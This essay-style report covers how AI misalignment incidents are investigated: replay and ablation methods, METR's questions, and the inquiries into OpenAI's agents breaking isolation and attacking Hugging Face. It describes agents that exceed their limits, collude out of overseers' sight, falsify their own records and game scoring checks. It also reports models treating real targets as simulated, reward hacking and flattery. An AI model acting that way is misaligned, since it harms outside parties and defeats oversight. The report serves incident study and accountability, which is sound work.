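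Drug trials offer two further ideas, the placebo and the dose response. Both proved useful in Anthropic's inquiry.

| Drug test | Equivalent for an AI model | Example from Anthropic's inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Dechallenge | Remove a suspected factor | With a fictitious company name in place of the real one, the research model never backed off |
| Rechallenge | Replay the same situation | With the real name, it backed off in 5.5% of replays |
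| Placebo | Insert neutral text | Neutral text in the model's reasoning raised this to 14% |
| Dose response | Vary the strength or position of a factor | A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came last, but in 40% if three turns followed it |

Without a placebo for comparison, investigators who inserted a sentence about safety and saw the rate rise to 14% might have credited its content, when any inserted sentence might have had the same effect. Inserting a statement that the target was real raised the rate to 100%, far more than the placebo did.

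Ablation also showed that two similar attacks had different causes. Adding signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 much more likely to write that its target might be real, but barely changed what it did. Only an unambiguous statement stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Opus 4.7 already described its target as real, and more evidence of this made no difference. But a banner forbidding access cut its actions against the company from about 69% of replays to 23%, and a direct instruction cut them to zero. Clearer statements of what is allowed would therefore probably help more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

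### When the model treats the replay as a test

Replaying a failure is a test, and a model may behave differently when its situation looks like one. It might behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it assumes that nothing it damages is real.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it rebuilt the capture-the-flag incidents as simulations. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way in its reasoning. Because the situation was in fact simulated, the investigators could not tell how often the models would take such actions on the real internet.

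In a related incident, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a security test, this time with internet access the testers had allowed. In the worst run, it created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. AISI (2026) investigated the model's behaviour, and Anthropic, the developer, published a parallel inquiry, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because the models recognised the test.

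The veterinary case would be especially hard to replay. The agent may have deleted the records because it mistook the live database for a test copy, but in a replay the database would be a test copy, so the agent's belief would be correct. The developer should at least fill the copy with realistic appointments and remove any label that identifies it as a copy. It should also report separately on runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test, although a model can react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

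### Comparing versions of the model

Comparing versions of a model shows when a behaviour began, which narrows the search for its cause. If a behaviour is absent from one checkpoint and present in a later one, with 15 more saved between them, the developer can test the middle one and keep halving the range. If the behaviour appeared once and stayed, the developer needs only four rounds of replays to find the two consecutive checkpoints between which it appeared.

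Developers make a cruder comparison between versions whenever they withdraw an update. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. This large-scale dechallenge (removing a suspected cause and seeing whether the problem stops) left little doubt that something in the update was responsible.

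OpenAI's first explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. On 2 May it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison (2025), writing under the same title, likened to a good postmortem of a service outage. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It did not report retraining the model without each change in turn, so this explanation remained a hypothesis.

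The account gave a stronger explanation of the organisational cause. OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

A model can also seem to change when its weights have not. In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic traced the decline to three overlapping faults in the software and servers that ran its models. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into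 English answers. The third could make the software overlook the most likely next fragment of text, and came from a hidden bug in a compiler, a program that translates code for the chips.

The three faults produced different symptoms on different machines, which made the complaints look inconsistent. Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations behind the complaints. If the engineers had replayed those conversations only on a server without these faults, they would have found nothing wrong. A replay should therefore use the original server settings as well as the original checkpoint.

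For the 2026 incidents, Anthropic compared models and checkpoints on "biased reasoning", its term for reading evidence in whatever way favours carrying on. A grading model scored 60 simulated runs per version from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in the later stage of its training and 1.7 near the end, so this stage appeared to reduce the problem. Comparisons between models are less informative because their training differed in many ways.

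Developers also have to test early checkpoints. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the failures behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so testing only the final version could not have caught them.

### Searching the training data

Developers can search the training data to check whether it included something like the failure, or whether training rewarded it. In reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results, a model attempts huge numbers of tasks. The developer can record each attempt and use software to search the records for the suspected behaviour.

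Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of attempts across five models. In about 42% of flagged Mythos 5 attempts, the largest group, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for a violation. Mythos 5 matched the incident more closely in about 0.025% of attempts, where it excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Many of these cases came from faulty computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. In one, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was "a sandbox anyway".

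A rate of 0.025% would still amount to 250 attempts in every million. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, which suggests that training was not consistently rewarding it. Anthropic found no single root cause.

A search of this kind finds only what the investigator thought to look for, and it cannot show that the examples it finds caused the later failure.

### Retraining without a suspected part

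A developer can test a suspected cause by retraining. It trains two copies of the model from an earlier checkpoint, identical except that one is trained without the suspected material, and compares how they behave. If the copy without the material behaves better, the material was probably a cause. This is expensive because it repeats part of the training, but it costs much less than retraining from the beginning.

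Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Training for the second left these tasks out and also penalised unnecessary questions to users. Staff found the second version more usable, and the company released it despite slightly worse results on safety tests. After the incidents, investigators resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a broader set of the impossible tasks. This model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

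The experiment shows that the extra training helps, but not where the biased reasoning came from. The midway checkpoint had already averaged 5.2.

Developers can also test a suspected cause by adding it instead of removing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 tasks that allowed reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the work. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, a model trained to hack its rewards carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did so. This shows that reward hacking in training can produce such an attack, but not that it caused the real one by OpenAI's agents.

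The same work uncovered an organisational cause. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty. Automated monitors had already flagged some of these tasks, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training.

### Examining the model's internal activity

Investigators can examine a model's internal activity to test whether its written reasoning matches the activity that produced it. Anthropic used a tool that translates patterns of this activity into short English descriptions. During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5's written reasoning explicitly described its surroundings as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these actions (19%), the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real.

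That may mean the model registered doubts it never wrote down. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and some of its descriptions could be innocent. For example, "building a justification for continuing" might describe a paragraph in which the model gives reasons to continue. Anthropic treated the results as weak evidence that counted only because they agreed with its other tests. It trusted the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. A developer should therefore not be able to satisfy a duty to investigate with a scan of the model's internal activity alone, even though this was the most technically demanding method.

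### How far the four inquiries got

Only the 2025 infrastructure inquiry fully identified a mechanism. The faults it found were in ordinary software, where engineers can find the bad line or setting, correct it and check that the symptom disappears. The other three inquiries concerned behaviour that came from training, and none traced that behaviour to a definite origin.

| Inquiry | Attribution | Mechanism | Organisational cause |
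|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, shutdown resistance | Never in doubt | Partly: conflicting instructions, but not their link to training | Not examined |
| OpenAI, flattery | Yes, to the update as a whole | Hypothesis only | Yes |
| Anthropic, infrastructure faults | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Anthropic, security tests | Yes | Partly: biased reasoning and recklessness, but no root cause in training | Partly |

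Three of these four inquiries would have failed a legal requirement to find the full mechanism, although all four produced useful findings. A more realistic law would require developers to run particular tests and report honestly what those tests leave unexplained.

### METR's list of questions

In all four inquiries, a company investigated its own product, although Google DeepMind also tested two of OpenAI's models. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which sets out what an outside inquiry should establish. Propensities are what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. The table pairs the main questions, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with possible methods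 for answering them.

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards? | Transcripts and system records |
| How did the agent's reasoning develop during the incident? | Transcripts, checked against its actions |
| Did it deceive people, or did several copies of the model collude? | Transcripts of every agent involved |
| Would it have done something worse in other circumstances? | Replay with changed factors |
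| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour? | Training-data search and retraining |
| Did the behaviour emerge suddenly or unexpectedly? | Comparison of checkpoints |
| Would the planned corrections reliably deal with the root causes? | Replay and retraining with the corrections in place |

To answer these questions, researchers would need to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and read complete transcripts or use the original test environments. They would also need to interview staff and search the training data with software. For the most thorough inquiries, METR also suggests experiments that remove parts of the training data. It wants independent researchers to lead, or at least review in depth, the investigation of the most serious incidents.

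METR estimates that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner, The Decoder reports. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended. OpenAI also brought in METR after the Hugging Face attack, on narrower terms.

The questions are mostly about the model and its training. Investigators could probably use them to find out why an agent deletes live databases, but not why nobody acted on a tester's warning six weeks before release. They would have to make good use of the staff interviews to learn that.

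## The 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face attack

On 29 July 2026, the day after it published its list of questions, METR agreed to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, was already conducting its own inquiry. Both sets of results came out on 26 August. They leave little doubt about attribution and partly explain how the attack happened, but contain much less about why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after several warnings.

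### The attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a description of a weakness in a piece of software and has to turn it into a working attack. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in closed environments that were supposed to have no internet access. To see the models' full ability, it also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products.

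About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found one another on an improvised message board. Some got onto the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

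When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, neither company knew who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July, OpenAI staff stopped the tests in response to an alarm about unusual activity inside the company's systems.

The following day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and said that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Comparing the two companies' records settled the attribution within about a day. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

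### Which warning should have started an investigation

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since late May.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
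| 4–5 July | A server that supplied software packages failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | They took the server offline, closed the weakness and let cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity linked to another ExploitGym test | They stopped the tests |

No AI law in force at the time clearly required an investigation at any of these points. The agents had not yet seriously harmed anyone outside OpenAI, and it was uncertain whether the EU's AI Act covered tests of unreleased models.

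Under a rule like the EU's for aviation occurrences, which applies even when no harm results, OpenAI's duty to investigate would have begun in late May, because by then employees had noticed that agents had crossed a boundary the company had set. OpenAI would only have needed to ask how the agents got out and whether others were doing the same, which did not require predicting an attack on Hugging Face.

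The start date matters a great deal. If the three-week timetable in the American consumer product rules had started on 26 May, it would have run out on 16 June, ten days before agents took administrator control of the package server. If it had started on 27 June, it would have run out on about 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face was over.

Waiting may also have made the research model worse. OpenAI trained it while agents had a message board and unauthorised internet access, so it may have learned some of the behaviour it showed in July during training.

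The warning of 27 June is the hardest to judge because agents that probe a network during a hacking test can appear to be doing their assigned task. If every such alarm started a formal investigation, staff would probably learn to close cases without much thought. But the responders had already connected this activity to agents using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network, neither of which was part of the test.

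By 5 July OpenAI had no good reason to wait, and it did investigate. Its responders found the weakness that had given agents control of the server, blocked it, and told the software's maker, JFrog, the next day. They worked out how the agents got in, but not why so many were trying. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that agents were communicating on a large scale. Tests resumed on 7 July, and an agent was back on the internet at 00:06 Universal Time.

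OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Staff who receive a severe alert should now pause the activity by default if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This seems a better rule than a deadline for finishing an inquiry, because it protects outsiders during the inquiry. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though nobody outside the company appears to have checked this.

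### The two inquiries

OpenAI's report is 37 pages long, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). It covers events from April to July, the behaviour that training had rewarded, and the company's planned corrections. To find out what had happened in training, OpenAI used software to review millions of past runs. Outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, assisted OpenAI's lawyers and checked key findings. The report does not specify which findings CrowdStrike checked or whether it disputed any.

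The other inquiry was much smaller. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the evidence. The evidence was about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. Their report is 91 pages long.

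OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how their reasoning developed
- whether they tried to hide what they were doing
- whether they worked together
- whether the design of the test contributed.

The first six questions resemble those on METR's general list, and OpenAI asked for the last one. A company has an obvious interest in an answer that points to a test written by someone else, but the question was fair and the answer turned out to be important.

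### How access changed the findings

The investigators originally planned a single two-day visit. If they had stopped there, their report would have been much less informative.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators understood |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Too little about what was missing to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | More about the agents' reasoning, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
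| 15–16 August | A further set of 1,196, partly overlapping, for about 1,300 in all | How the agents' joint projects developed, and that agents had falsified some of their own records |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and then invited the investigators back.

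The new transcripts came from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board, whether or not it showed signs of an intrusion. This time the investigators matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be as low as about 95%, but that is still far above the earlier 30%.

Some of what they learned was basic. They had thought a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of some project, and discovered on the third visit that it belonged to an agent. A successor using a version of the same name had been one of the main organisers, handing out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

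The investigators also found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained actions that an agent had disguised. These were small and obvious trials, and they saw no sign of a larger deception, but they could not rule one out. Any investigator who relies on transcripts now has to check whether the agents could have altered them.

The sampling test is probably the most reusable part of the inquiry. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they had two separate sets of evidence, the messages and the transcripts, and could use one to measure the gaps in the other. But the test gave them no power to make OpenAI fill those gaps. On 3 August they had sent a detailed request for broader data and offered to proceed without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted the offer because assembling the data would take substantial time, and reversed that decision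 only after the sampling results.

### The limits on the outside inquiry

OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later. That period excluded the warnings in May and the days after 13 July, up to 19 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

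Because OpenAI had locked the research model away, even from its own researchers, the investigators could not replay the attack with it or test suspected causes one at a time. The agreement also excluded:

- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether it belonged to a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its corrections worked.

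OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how the research model was trained and used. However, the investigators were free to describe the general terms of their work. Wijk and colleagues also state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted, so readers can see where some of the omissions are.

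The investigators were also under a less visible pressure, because they hoped to be invited back. In a footnote, they acknowledge knowing that a harsh report might discourage developers from letting outsiders in, and say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but an accident investigator with a legal right of access would not have to weigh that risk.

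The investigators also depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI system that had taken part in the attack. Many transcripts ran to millions of fragments of text, far too much for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on that system. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third made an agent's plainly deceptive conduct sound harmless.

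The investigators checked what they could and found no case of deliberate lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed one. A developer or an outside investigator could reduce this risk by having a model from another company repeat part of the analysis and by planting known examples of misconduct to see whether the software finds them.

### What the inquiries established

The strongest part of the investigation is its attribution of the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's records match Hugging Face's, and the transcripts show individual agents carrying out the attack. The investigators could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

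The account explains the mechanism well where it covers the agents' setting. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Many of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they were allowed to work on a task for longer.

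Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained those answers. Their main aim was to get past this check, not to steal the answers, and they put most of their effort into it. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face about the scoring software. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in it.

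OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. They attacked another company because of a rule that OpenAI was not applying.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, but most of them carried on. A few held back from particular steps, and one declined to take part. The investigators' software found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. The fact that many agents recognised the existing rules counts against treating the attack as a simple misunderstanding of the instructions, though clearer rules might have helped.

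#### What OpenAI found in its training

Training is a plausible explanation for that behaviour. According to OpenAI, in training runs that fed into the research model, agents cheated more often and increasingly probed their surroundings for ways around obstacles, especially when the tools they were supposed to use did not work. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

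Training sometimes rewarded this directly. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI believes the habit of improvising communication channels grew out of legitimate training in teamwork, where agents do better by cooperating.

This is more than OpenAI established about GPT-4o's flattery in 2025, but the evidence still consists only of trends. The company does not report retraining the model without the faulty tasks to see whether the habits disappeared. Anthropic's experiment with a model trained to cheat makes the explanation more plausible but does not prove it for OpenAI's model. No outsider has been able to check the explanation, because the agreed scope excluded training.

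OpenAI ran one test resembling an ablation in reverse, in which it gave agents the system prompt and surrounding software from its commercial coding product. Their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its previous level. If that result holds up, the research setting contributed heavily to the attack. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, and its report does not identify the model used.

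#### What remains unknown about the organisation

The reports contain some evidence of an organisational cause. OpenAI had monitored agents' written reasoning mainly when staff used coding agents, and less closely during research tests. Its procedures treated security problems and misbehaving models as separate kinds of incident, but this incident involved both. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may halt a test.

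OpenAI has not publicly explained what the team that saw the unauthorised internet access in May did with the information, or what the people who approved the restart on 7 July knew about the message board. Its report neither mentions nor rules out pressure to finish the tests quickly. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Forlini noticed that the company did not publish the exact prompt it had given the agents, which also matters for understanding how the failure happened.

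An investigator allowed to interview the on-call staff and read their messages might answer most of these questions in a few days, without access to the secret model. The answers would probably be more useful to other developers than more detail about what the agents wrote to one another.

### An excellent precedent, or not independent?

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations of this kind. OpenAI brought them in during its own inquiry, shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and let them return twice.

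Critics replied that the inquiry was not independent in any ordinary sense. OpenAI chose the period, agreed the questions, could delete text and could decide whether to invite the same people next time. Some critics praised the three investigators but criticized the company, which they thought had gained credit for an independent investigation without submitting to one. Others thought the team was far too small.

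The critics are right about the terms, since a manufacturer that takes part in an NTSB investigation can't decide which weeks the NTSB examines. But the investigators did more than repeat OpenAI's account. They published findings that embarrassed the company, and their sampling test led it to hand over more than four times as many transcripts. The inquiry is best understood as an independent analysis of evidence that OpenAI selected. It is a fragile precedent because the next developer can offer worse terms or none.

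### Requests from Congress and later discoveries

On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for the logs of their recent incidents. Both companies sent some information but not the logs. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), published on 2 September, Casar called both replies insufficient and asked for new ones by 15 September. He also objected to the limited scope of the investigation into the attack.

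Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry a week later. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and requested a wide range of documents. He called the company reckless for not taking stronger action once its researchers knew agents had gone rogue, and complained that its report left out many important details. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models' safety.

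*Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially responded to the two senators by saying it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. That did not meet the request for documents. Complete logs contain working attack methods and trade secrets, which are good reasons not to publish them, but those reasons do not rule out showing the logs to an official in confidence.

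According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI in late August, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. Unlike a letter from a member of Congress, a subpoena in itself compels a company to hand over evidence, unless a court sets it aside. The strongest demand for evidence therefore came from a state's general legal powers rather than any law about AI.

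Meanwhile, outside researchers had found what looked like more of the agents' activity. Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* describes nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. Others reported signs of similar activity on other sites. An agent's description of itself is weak evidence of who was running it, but OpenAI could compare the posts with its own transcripts and network records.

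Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had given METR and Redwood any data about the German site, whether it had refused them anything they requested, and why it had limited the period they could examine. He also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was harder to monitor than earlier models. Much of what investigators learned about the July attack came from reasoning the agents had written in more or less readable English, and researchers warned that technical changes in Astra could make a similar investigation more difficult.

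The researchers who found the German site suggested that OpenAI had known about it by June and had cut off its agents' access. If so, the company had one more warning before the attack than its report describes. Blumenthal gave OpenAI until 24 September to say when it had first learned that its agents were using outside websites in this way.

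## Who should investigate and who may use the findings

OpenAI decided who could examine the attack on Hugging Face, and for how long. In general, a developer can investigate alone, invite outsiders for a single case, give outside evaluators ongoing access, or answer to a public body with legal powers. In every case, the findings may later be used in a lawsuit, and people who know this will be careful about what they say and write down.

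| Arrangement | Knowledge of the system | Speed | Independence | Power to compel evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Highest | Days for first findings | None | Only over its own staff and records |
| Invited outsiders | High, within agreed limits | Weeks | Partial, because the developer sets the terms | None |
| Evaluators with standing access | Can become high | Could start the same day | Partial, because the developer can end the access | None |
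| Public body | Low at first | Months or years | Highest, if separate from the regulator | Yes |

### The developer alone

A developer working alone can investigate very quickly because it doesn't have to negotiate access to the records, which might take outsiders a week. Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July 2026 and a week later published an account of three incidents, with an explanation and a list of changes.

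The developer also knows the most about its own models. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and would gain from more outside testing, concedes that developers have far more context for investigating their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly acquire. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, argues for similar reasons that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but not replace them. This is a good reason to make the developer do most of the investigating, but it doesn't settle who should check the result.

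Anthropic's case shows why outsiders should review a developer's investigation. The company later withdrew part of its July explanation, and it deserves credit because no law required it to. According to Anthropic, staff found the January incident, which the first search had missed, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for outside review therefore improved the inquiry before METR had read anything.

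### Invited outsiders

Outside investigators invited by the developer can draw on its knowledge and bring their own reputation. This helps a company that has investigated honestly but expects nobody to believe its findings.

Anthropic's September 2026 agreement with METR is more generous than OpenAI's. It covers all four incidents, including the January one, which Anthropic had not yet examined in depth. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The first term is eight weeks, compared with the six days METR's team spent at OpenAI, and Anthropic intends to let METR take as much time as it considers necessary.

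But both sides must agree to an extension, and an intention does not bind the company. The developer also decides which incidents to invite outsiders to investigate. Public pressure makes an invitation likely after an attack on another AI company, but no developer is likely to invite METR to find out why 41,000 veterinary appointments disappeared.

### Evaluators with standing access

Outsiders with standing access are already at the company when something goes wrong. They know the systems and the staff, and they may notice warning signs before anyone is harmed. An evaluator at OpenAI in late May could have asked why agents were using a message board.

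Apollo Research has made the fullest case for this arrangement. It argues that failures can arise early in training, and suggests that a third party could review sensitive material and publish only its conclusion, making the developer's claims more credible without exposing secrets. It adds that evaluators could pool their expertise across several developers, but only if such access becomes normal. Apollo Research (2026) also argues that evaluators need access to a model's internals, because a model may recognise that it is being tested.

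Independent evaluators' access has widened quickly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a month. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment.

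The rules on publication changed too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, although the company removed nothing. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can no longer veto METR's conclusions. It can still redact non-public information, but METR can disclose that material was redacted and whether a finding depended on it.

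The first major test of these terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers got a table of what METR could and could not discuss. The table is better than silent deletion, but outsiders still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

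Independence is the main weakness. Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Its other large evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, seems to fall short. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government money would be better but says neither exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

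In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges suggests that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

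Social ties do not prove bias, and METR's people published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. The criticism about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but an AI developer can remove its evaluators, a power banks do not have over their supervisors.

### A public body with legal powers

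A public investigator can demand records from an unwilling developer, and from the customer, the hosting company and anyone else who holds evidence. It can also examine why managers ignored a warning, a question that a company may exclude when it invites outside investigators.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, an early proposal from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended an independent agency that would investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents and propose safety measures, as transport boards do. After the Hugging Face attack, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and hire outside experts such as METR. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they pointed out that everyone known to have examined the attack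 had done so with OpenAI's consent.

Their plan includes protections for developers. An investigation would open only after a defined trigger and would cover only the incident, the law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority over the others. Developers might welcome having one agency take priority, since OpenAI has had to deal with several members of Congress, a state subpoena and a lawsuit over the same events.

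No government appears to have created a general AI investigation board by December 2026. Several bodies have part of what one would need:

- The EU's AI Office can demand information and access to models, but it also enforces the AI Act, so it might have to investigate its own decisions.
- Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical skill but examines companies' models by agreement.
- The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private assessors, whom a federal official could send in after an incident.
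- The Dutch Safety Board can investigate incidents in many industries. It reported in 2021 on security holes in Citrix software, so a country with such a board could probably begin with AI incidents without founding a new agency.

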